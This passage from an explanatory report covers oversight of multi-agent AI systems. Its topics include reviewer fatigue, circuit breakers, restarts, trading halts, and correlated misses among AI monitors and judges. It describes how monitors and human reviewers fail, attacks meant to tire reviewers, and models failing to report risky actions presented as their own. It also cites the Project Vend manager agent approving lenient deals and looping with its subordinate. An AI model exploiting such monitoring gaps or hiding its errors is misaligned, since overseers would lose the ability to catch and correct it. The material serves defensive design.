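If the invoice company also took an hour to act on an alert and another to investigate it, an alert after 14:00 would come too late. The number of alerts matters even more. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts. At ten minutes per alert, the confirming arrangement above would take about three hours of one person's time a day. The local monitor alone would take 85 hours, and the independent arrangement 117 hours, or about 15 people.

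People also perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent, according to research cited in *Cry Wolf* (2020). The paper notes that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%, which presumably means that more than 95% of their alarms are false. By that measure, the rate for the local monitor in the example is 98%.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar effect in people approving AI agents' actions. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

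According to the published counts, auto mode blocked 937 commands, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Letting either reviewer stop a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the commands that auto mode allowed.

This study probably understates how well human review can work. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one by one refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Human catch rates are therefore not fixed, but the two experiments don't show why they differ, because they used different actions and different numbers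 of requests.

The person on call is another confirming layer, so their catch rate is multiplied by those of the other layers. If eight real alerts a day reach someone who recognises 60% of them, that person stops about five harmful actions, compared with about one at 13.6%. A reviewer whose alerts are nearly half real should do better than testers who had clicked through dozens of harmless requests, but may still make the wrong decision on some alerts.

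An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster could send the invoice company fifty invoices with trivial discrepancies before the fraudulent one. Merging repeated alerts would help, as it would have in the triage test by Boston and colleagues.

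People may also pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Users will reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans.

### Can people review agents that work at machine speed?

Critics object that a person cannot meaningfully supervise agents that take thousands of actions a day. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents require more than a human in the loop, and discusses later auditing, real-time monitoring and steering the agent as separate practices. Auto mode supports part of the objection. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, told InfoQ (2026) that with auto mode on, the AI now approves actions as well as taking them.

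Human reviewers do not have to work as fast as the agents if the most dangerous actions can be held for review. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on Claude, Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions a day would include 80 to hold. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 13 hours, which two people could cover in a day.

The share will be higher in some businesses. Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and Claude classified each call without the steps around it. The invoice company makes more than 300 payments a day, so it could not telephone every supplier, but it could hold only the payments to newly changed accounts. Its circuit breaker is based on the assumption that there will be at most five of these a day. Holding them until 16:00 causes no delay, because the bank does not collect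 any payments before then.

Holding irreversible actions helps only if the software identifies them as irreversible. The scheduling agent described by Wang and colleagues cancelled an appointment before finding a new one, and a system that treated cancellation as a routine change would not have held that action.

A hold doesn't guarantee careful review either. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, yet it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That recommendation is consistent with the test result if the person has few decisions to make and time to look for evidence. In the invoice case, the person would get that evidence by phoning the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, not the one on the invoice.

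## Circuit breakers and automatic shutdown

The agents keep working while the person on call phones the supplier. A reading agent takes about 40 seconds per invoice, so it could process another 15 during a ten-minute call. A circuit breaker can stop it almost immediately, before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

### Closed, open and half-open

The programmer Michael Nygard popularised software circuit breakers in his book *Release It!* as a way to protect programs that call other programs over a network. Many programs retry a failed call immediately. In his slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard argues that this rarely helps, because a fault in a remote service tends to last for minutes or even hours. Meanwhile, the retries tie up the caller and add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

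A circuit breaker sits between the caller and the service. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current only when closed. While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and counts the failures. When the count reaches a limit, the breaker opens and refuses every call. After a waiting time, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise it opens again for another waiting time.

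```
limit = 5 failures
wait  = 10 minutes
state = CLOSED
failures = 0

to make a call:
    if state is HALF-OPEN: refuse     (a trial is already running)
    if state is OPEN:
        if the wait is not over: refuse
        state = HALF-OPEN             (this call is the trial)
    make the call
    if it succeeds:
        state = CLOSED
        failures = 0
    otherwise:
        failures = failures + 1
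        if state is HALF-OPEN or failures >= limit:
            state = OPEN
            start the wait
```

Each success sets the count back to zero, so only an unbroken run of failures opens this breaker. Suppose that 30% of an agent's records start to fail a format check. On average, the agent would process about 590 records before five failed in a row, or nearly 24 hours of work at 25 records an hour. A breaker set to open after three failures in the last 20 records would open after about ten records. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, suggests using a failure rate in this way and setting separate limits for different errors, such as ten for timeouts but three for failed connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts the failures within a given period.

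Agents are slower than most software, which exposes a flaw in the pseudocode. If a 40-second step starts while the breaker is closed and succeeds after the breaker has opened, the late success closes the breaker again. Nygard warns programmers about state changes during a long call. A version for agents would have to ignore results from steps that started before the breaker opened.

### What to count and what to cut off

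A network call has clearly failed if it returns an error or no answer. For an agent, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and how much to shut down after too many failures. The limits in this table are only examples.

| What the breaker counts | Possible limit | What it cuts off | How a failure could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that fail a check | Three of an agent's last 20 | The agent | The wrong records pass the check |
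| Spending | 20% above the busiest day of the past month | The payment tool | The wrong payment is for an ordinary amount |
| The same message or tool call, repeated | Three times in ten minutes | The link between two agents, or between an agent and a tool | The agent words each request differently |
| Claims that contradict a confirmed record | Two agents using the same claim | Payments that depend on the claim, in every team | The confirmed record is itself wrong |
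| Agents running at the same time | 20 | The ability to start more agents | The existing agents cause the damage |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest measurements for a whole market of agents, including rapid increases in transactions between them, one group taking an abnormal share of the resources, and the rate at which new tools appear. The mildest response would be to make each transaction more expensive. After a halt, full operation would resume only once the problem had been diagnosed and, if necessary, brought under control.

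That condition works better than a fixed waiting time when the problem is wrong information. An overloaded server may recover in ten minutes because its queue empties, but a wrong number in the supplier file will still be there. The trial call also needs to change, because a trial request to a server is usually harmless but a trial payment could go to the wrong account. The company could instead test the agent on invoices whose correct results it already knows, including the one that caused the problem, and keep the output away from the other agents.

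The narrowest breaker that works blocks payments to this one supplier in all three teams. As with an alert under review, stopping only the first team would leave the other two able to use the wrong number, and stopping all twelve agents would hold up every other supplier.

Nygard recommends dividing a system in advance with boundaries he calls bulkheads, after the walls inside a ship's hull. Each invoice team could keep its own copy of the supplier file and accept new account numbers from the other teams only after someone had confirmed them. The teams' copies would sometimes differ, but a wrong number could not reach all three within minutes.

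### The cost of a higher limit

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but gives an error more time to spread. In the earlier illustration of a twelve-agent mesh, the average number of wrong agents rose from one to 5.0 after one round and 10.9 after two. Suppose a monitor flags 65% of the outputs that contain the wrong number. On average, it would have flagged 3.9 outputs by the end of the first round and 11.0 by the end of the second. A breaker with a limit of three flagged outputs would therefore typically open after one round, with five agents to correct. With a limit of ten, it would open after two rounds, when nearly every agent has the error. If a round takes 40 seconds, the person on call would have no chance to act between those two points.

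This calculation assumes that the monitor judges each output separately. If the monitor accepts the number once because it looks valid, it will probably accept every copy, and the breaker will never open. A boundary between teams limits the spread even if the breaker never opens, because an error in a closed-off team of four can reach only those four agents.

### Restarting a process and restarting an agent

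A breaker that cuts off an agent also stops its useful work. Erlang's supervision trees restart the failed part instead. Armstrong's (2003) thesis on building reliable systems in Erlang describes supervisor processes that restart only the crashed worker if the workers' tasks are unrelated, and stop and restart all the workers if they depend on each other. *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of the Erlang user guide, adds the option of restarting the crashed process and those that started after it. This would suit a team of agents that processes invoices in sequence. If the reading agent fails, the three later agents may already have used its record and should restart too, but a failure in the payment agent does not affect the reading.

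Restarts also have a limit. In Armstrong's example, a supervisor process itself fails if it has to restart its workers more than five times in 1,000 seconds. According to the user guide, it first stops all its workers, and the supervisor process above it then either restarts it or stops too. This keeps a process from crashing and restarting forever for the same reason. The invoice company would need a stricter limit, because a reading agent handles only about seven invoices in 1,000 seconds, and six of them would have to fail before the problem reached the supervisor process above.

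Restarting an agent also repairs less than restarting an ordinary program. Armstrong demonstrates a process that stores a value in its memory. After he makes it crash and the supervisor process restarts it, asking for the value returns an error because the restart has cleared the memory. Clearing the memory is often what makes a restart work, because it also removes any corrupted data. A restarted agent loses its context too, but it then rereads the invoice and the supplier file, so if the wrong number is in the file, the agent adopts it again. The restart would also erase any instruction that was only in the agent's context, such as the noon order to hold payments to a supplier, and it would not cancel any payment order the agent had already sent to the bank.

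A restart can help with random errors because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent may respond differently to identical input. An agent that misreads a certain invoice one time in five will probably read it correctly on the second attempt, but a restart probably won't help if it misreads the invoice nine times in ten.

It may make sense to restart before anyone knows whether there is a fault. In a doctoral thesis on restarting small parts of a program, Candea reports that doing so at the slightest hint of failure made a system more available, even when the detector was prone to false alarms. A small restart is so quick that an unnecessary one does little harm. The local monitors with a threshold of 2 raise about 14 false alarms an hour. Repeating a step after each one would take about nine minutes of agent time in total, while a person who spent ten minutes on each would need over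 two hours. The company can therefore set a lower threshold for repeating a step than for calling a person. But the agent has to repeat the step before any other agent uses the output, and repeating it can introduce new mistakes. In the MASC tests, automatic corrections after false alarms probably spoiled correct steps.

### Errors that crash nothing

A supervisor process acts when a worker crashes. Armstrong writes that a running system has no built-in definition of an error. If there is no specification, his working definition of an error is something that makes the program crash.

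An agent that wrongly copies the finance company's number still delivers a complete record on time, so the breaker in the pseudocode counts a success and resets its failure count to zero. If the breaker counted only crashes and timeouts, it would stay closed even when the agent got every account number wrong.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The system had circuit breakers and 4,286 automated tests. By the end of the study, after about three months of operation, it had 22 published incident reports. That count does not show how many of the incidents a better breaker could have stopped. The system also had only one human operator, so it may not be typical.

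Armstrong's rules for programmers suggest a partial remedy, which is for a program to report an error when its specification does not cover a situation. He complains that many programmers instead guess what the specification ought to have said, and language models often guess too. The company could tell the reading agent to stop and report whenever an invoice shows two account numbers, so that a breaker can count what would otherwise be an unreported mistake. A fixed rule that searches for a second account number would be more dependable, because it would work even if the agent failed to follow its instructions.

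### Checkpoints, undoing and falling back

After a breaker has opened, the company has to return the system to a state it can trust. The Amazon Web Services guide *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends dividing an agent's work into stages, saving the result of each stage and checking it before the next one starts. It also recommends classifying a failure before responding to it. The system retries after a temporary fault, uses a fallback for a persistent one, and refers a fault to a person only when it cannot recover.

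TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by the technology chief of the software company Diagrid, describes a ten-step task that fails at step nine. With a checkpoint after every step, the agent can resume at step nine without repeating the first eight. This works if the fault arose at step nine. If a wrong number entered at step two and caused trouble only at step nine, every checkpoint from step two onward contains it, and the agent would resume with the same wrong number. The invoice company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before 9:00, but at first nobody would know that the error began at 9:00.

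Restoring the whole supplier file to its earlier state would also delete every correct change made since. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed runs of multi-agent systems, notes that such a run can contain both a chain of affected results and work that is still useful. To separate the two, the software has to record which results depend on which. The company could then restore one supplier's entry, recreate the payment orders that used it and leave everything else alone.

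Actions outside the system get harder to undo as time passes. The company can cancel the payment order until 16:00. After that, it can only ask for the money back, which is a new action that may fail. It can't unsend a message, only send a correction. The software could store how to reverse each type of outside action and the deadline for doing so, and hold any action without an entry until a person approves it.

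The company still has invoices to process during the repair. Armstrong's principle is that a system that cannot perform its task should try a simpler one, and that protecting the system from damage matters more as the tasks become simpler. The agents could first limit payments to suppliers whose accounts have not changed. If that also failed, they could read and match invoices without paying anyone, and as a last resort the software could store incoming invoices for later. Nygard notes that queuing critical work may require new business rules, so managers would have to decide in advance which suppliers can wait. *Circuit Breaker* mentions showing slightly old data when current data is unavailable. If a supplier's bank account is disputed, the old number is safer because earlier payments to it reached the supplier.

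A complete shutdown also takes preparation, because stopping a supervisor agent does not necessarily stop the agents below it. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor agent pass its shutdown on to every agent it directs. They also recommend giving each agent a time limit as a backup, so that it stops by itself if it loses its supervisor.

An Erlang supervisor process signals a worker to stop, waits for a set time (half a second in Armstrong's example) and then ends it by force. The user guide advises caution about waiting indefinitely, because the shutdown would then depend on the worker. The software that runs the agents should likewise end their programs and withdraw their access to tools, since a message telling a model to stop may have no effect. Erlang also stops processes in the reverse of their starting order. In an invoice team whose payment agent started last, that agent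 would stop first, so no new payment orders would go out while the others shut down.

### Trading halts

There is little direct evidence about circuit breakers on language-model agents. Tomašev and colleagues did not test theirs. Xie and colleagues tested a message-screening layer with a breaker that activates after repeated rejections, but they did not evaluate the breaker separately. Stock exchanges have much more experience with breakers, because the United States introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987.

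US share prices were already falling before regular trading began at 9:30 on 24 August 2015. The most heavily traded fund was more than 5% below its previous closing price, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission staff note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards against a crash then delayed trading in many New York shares, including nearly half of those held by exchange-traded funds. Without current prices for these shares, the funds' prices fell rapidly, which set off 1,278 further halts. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, these halts affected 327 funds and similar products. That is an average of nearly four halts each. A fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply, although its shares are listed on a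 different exchange, so the delays in New York may not fully explain the swings.

A breaker on agents could do similar damage if it removed information that other agents need. Suppose it blocks the supplier file, and the payment agents are instructed to use the account number on the invoice whenever the file is unavailable. Every payment would then go to the account on the invoice, even if that number was wrong. Before relying on a breaker, the company should test what the remaining agents do when each part of the system is missing.

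China's experience shows the risk of setting the limit too tight. In January 2016 the country introduced a market-wide breaker with a limit of 5%, compared with 7% in the United States. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

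Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by Vereckey, recommends setting the limit in relation to a market's normal variation, which is larger in China than in the United States. The same advice applies to the invoice company's limit of five payments a day to newly changed accounts. If genuine payments to these accounts average two a day and are independent of each other, the breaker will block all payments on about 1.7% of days, or roughly once every three months. If the average rises to four, it will block them on about one day in five, which is often enough that somebody will soon switch it off.

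The prospect of a halt can also make one more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with and without a breaker. In the model, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell before it starts, which pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Data on US stock index futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model, with more trading and larger price swings as the market approached the limit. But a market near the limit has already fallen a long way and might be turbulent without any breaker, so the conclusion that the breaker contributed depends partly on the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares with individual price ceilings. By one measure, the magnet effect of those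 ceilings became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker's limit.

The magnet effect requires participants who know about the limit and gain something by acting before it is reached. The invoice agents might have neither the knowledge nor the incentive, unless their instructions mention the limit and tell them to complete as many payments as possible. The company's staff are more likely to cause it. If the sixth payment to a changed account blocks everything, anyone waiting for such a payment has a reason to push it through early, perhaps with less checking.

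Chen also recommends looking for direct signs of malfunction instead of relying on the price alone. He found no obvious sign that the market had stopped working properly when the US breaker halted trading four times within ten days in March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by price. The invoice company could likewise count only the changed accounts that nobody has confirmed with the supplier. A busy day of genuine changes would then not trip the breaker, as long as someone had called the suppliers to confirm them.

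### Power lines and repeated calls

Power grids use protective relays, which disconnect a line when they measure signs of a fault. On 14 August 2003, after several lines in Ohio had failed, more current flowed through the remaining ones and the voltage dropped. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the relay on one important line reacted to this combination as if it were a short circuit. When the relay disconnected the line, its load shifted to other lines, and more relays disconnected those in turn, leaving about 50 million people without power.

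The relays protected individual lines and equipment, but each disconnection left more load for the rest of the grid. The same could happen to the invoice teams if the company reassigned work automatically. When a breaker cuts off one team, the other two each get 50% more work. If their breakers respond to slow processing, one of those breakers may open too, leaving the last team with three times its usual load. The company could avoid this by holding the first team's invoices in a queue until that team is working again. The comparison applies only to workload, since a wrong account number does no more harm when another team has stopped.

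A related problem in computing is an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of such failures, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the risk with a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90% of the requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. When the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Users and programs whose requests time out then try again, and these retries can keep the database overloaded after the initial shock has passed.

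Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and in over 55% engineers had to reduce load directly, for instance by dropping requests. The sample contains mainly failures serious enough for a public report. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, calls metastable failures rare and reports that ordinary protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

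This evidence applies to agents more directly than evidence from stock markets, because agents call the same kinds of servers as other software and may have several layers of retries. Suppose the software that connects an agent to the supplier file tries each lookup three times, the agent tries three times when that fails, and the supervisor agent assigns the invoice up to three times. One failed lookup can then become 27 calls. The AWS guidance recommends a retry budget, which limits the total number of attempts, and increasing, randomized waits so that the agents do not all retry at once. A breaker on the supplier file, shared by all twelve agents, would also help by blocking further lookups after the first few timeouts. The invoices would wait in a queue until a trial lookup succeeded.

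## When several monitors miss the same failure

A failure that is hard for one monitor to notice is usually hard for the next one too, so multiplying the monitors' miss rates usually gives far too low an estimate of how many failures get past all of them. The invoice company, for example, has six layers that could stop a wrong account number before the money leaves. If each layer missed one failure in ten, multiplying those rates would give one failure in a million getting past all six, but that calculation assumes the layers' misses are unrelated.

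### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of all failures, and either of them can raise an alert, so a failure gets through only if both miss it. Call the share that both miss q. If the monitors are independent, q is p². The correlation r measures how far q lies above that, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two monitors always miss the same failures:

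r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for q gives the joint miss rate:

q = p² + r · p(1 − p)

If p is 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when the monitors are independent. When r is 0.5, it rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. A company with ten wrong bank details a month would miss an average of one every ten months at the lower rate and more than one every two months at the higher rate.

Dividing q by p gives the chance that the second monitor misses a failure that the first has missed. At r = 0.5, that chance is 55%, so a second monitor that catches 90% of all failures would catch only 45% of those the first one missed, which are the ones the company most needs it to catch. It would still be worth having, since it cuts the share of failures that go undetected from 10% to 5.5%.

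With three or more monitors, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all of them miss the same failure. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of failures and each pair misses 5.5% together. All three could then miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of failures together, depending on how much the pairs' joint misses overlap. At 5.5%, the third monitor catches none of the failures that the first two both miss.

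### Programs that failed together

The same worry arose before language models in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

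Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and each common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. The students had independently made the same mistakes. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but pointed out that they had studied only one problem.

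In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

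Majority voting still cut failures by about two thirds. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. Based on the expected number of joint failures, groups of three would have averaged well below one failure if the programs had failed independently.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Monitors could fail together for the same reason, because a company may give them all the same instructions. If every monitor has to check that the account number "matches the invoice", each will accept the finance company's number in the footer, whichever model it runs on.

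### Language models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly, using data from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while 33% would be expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, they matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

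More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than five points. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happens, so they are not values of r.

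*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, uses a measure closer to r. It subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies from the agreement observed between two models, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate monitors, this equals r. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

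Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards the agents whose errors it shares. The comparison shows only a correlation, because testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to another without also making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that.

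All these models are at least a year and a half old, but recent ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with reference answers. The table gives their results for 400 pairs. The "equivalent number" is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical evidence as n correlated ones.

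| Judges | Average accuracy | Average r | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six large and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

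The three leading models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The formula for two monitors gives nearly the same result. With a miss rate p of 8% and a correlation r of 0.56, both monitors miss 4.8% of the time, which is 7.4 times the independent rate. The models were choosing between two responses rather than watching an agent, so the value for a pair of real monitors could be higher or lower.

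Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). This was about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though the exact ratio is uncertain with only 17 cases. No vote among these models could have produced a correct answer to those problems.

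### A manager with its subordinate's faults

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small case of shared blind spots in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran a shop in the company's offices. In the first phase, it worked alone, lost money and gave away too many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

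Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop revenue just as discounts do. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, so it is unclear whether the manager saved any money. The shop started to make a profit, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. Claudius had meanwhile received a newer model, better tools and new instructions.

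Anthropic says the manager shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected, and the manager called the idea brilliant and drafted terms. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights, the two agents exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which suggests that a manager can get drawn into a loop as easily as the agent it supervises.

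A trial at the Wall Street Journal went no better. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the shop gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a games console, and the journalists later staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager agent.

Anthropic never ran the shop with a manager built on a different model, so the shared model is a plausible but unproven explanation. The manager's job may also have contributed, since it came with its own revenue targets. Both agents were trained to be helpful, which Anthropic suspects led to many of the bad decisions.

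### When an extra layer makes things worse

In the cases so far, an extra monitor at worst added nothing. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a safety device can cause an accident that could not have happened without it. In his account, serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to step in, and a safety device is one more part with its own failures and interactions. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

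Knight and Leveson mention a milder version of the problem in a footnote, where they note that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability because it adds components. In a multi-agent system, other agents may also read the text of an alert. If the group-level monitor warns the supervisor agent about the changed account and quotes the finance company's number, the supervisor has that number in its context a second time and may copy it into the next instruction. The MASC tests provide some direct evidence that a monitor can do harm, since a weak judge that triggered automatic corrections left the group less accurate than it had been with no judge.

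Perrow's argument applies less to a monitor that only reads records and calls a person. Such a monitor can't change what the agents do, so it adds few interactions. The argument applies most to monitors that rewrite messages, hold payments or restart agents.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards can mean less security. Each guard may neglect the job because others are on duty, and managers who believe they have extra protection may take more risks. A larger force is also more likely to include a thief.

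At the invoice company, the person on call might skip calling the supplier because the group-level monitor has already passed the payment. Managers might do more damage if they add a second monitor and then let the agents accept new account numbers more freely. If r is 0.5, the second monitor cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%, so the company loses as much money as it did with one monitor once the agents handle 1.8 times as many risky changes. Managers who assumed the monitors' misses were independent would expect a miss rate of 1% and might allow ten times as many.

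No one knows how often this happens with AI monitors. The closest evidence is an Anthropic test in which paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but they may have done so because they were tired, not because they trusted a second check.

### Making monitors fail differently

**Different models.** The evidence for running the monitor on another company's model is disappointing. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between large models from different providers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. In Chen's tests on mixed questions, the correlation was only slightly lower across model families (0.46) than within them (0.53). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

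*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 within a cluster of other models. A company therefore can't infer how similar two models are from who made them.

Mixing models of different ability seems to work better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between large and small models. To calculate what that is worth, the formula has to allow for unequal miss rates p₁ and p₂:

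q = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

A large judge that is wrong 8% of the time and a small one that is wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong on about 3.6% of cases. Two such large judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8%, so the much weaker model is the more useful second judge here. But if it also misjudged 34% of harmless actions, and either judge could raise an alert, the company would get about 3,400 false alarms from 10,000 actions. Such errors may be why adding the small models to the six large ones in the table raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

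Human reviewers can add little to a model monitor even when their misses are only weakly correlated with the model's. In Anthropic's test, the published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and auto mode's, but the testers missed so many commands that they stopped almost nothing auto mode had let through.

**Checks without a language model.** A rule that holds every payment to a changed account works however convincing the invoice looks, so it need not fail when a model does. None of the studies of correlated errors compared a rule with a model, so the case for using such rules rests mostly on argument. Project Vend offers some indirect support. Anthropic counts fixed procedures among its most effective changes, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Software that always displayed what an item had cost also made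 sales at a loss less likely. But if the same person writes the rule and the monitors' instructions, a case that person never thought of will get past both.

Two monitors that read the same supplier file will both accept what is in it. The best evidence for giving them different sources is from experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which an error in the agents' shared input did far more damage than an error in one agent's input. The experiments tested agents answering questions, but monitors that depend on one file are in the same position. A record that the agents cannot write to also protects against an agent that alters its own log.

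The way an action is presented to a monitor also affects whether the monitor reports it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues showed models the same action either as something the model had just done in the conversation or as new material from a user. The models failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared as their own. Telling a model that the action came from a copy of itself did not have this effect. A company with only one model can therefore remove this bias by starting the monitor in a fresh context. A fresh context would not fill gaps in the model's knowledge, such as the one about onion contracts.

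Bisconti and colleagues argue that supervisors need clearly divided powers, different signals and more than one way to observe the agents, not just more levels of supervision. They have not tested this. Seymour Cash had the kind of combined role they warn against, since it pursued the sales target and also decided which discounts were acceptable. Anthropic had more success with another agent that designed merchandise, and thinks this was partly because the roles were clearly separate. But that was a division of work, so it gives little evidence of whether an independent reviewer would have stopped the onion contract.

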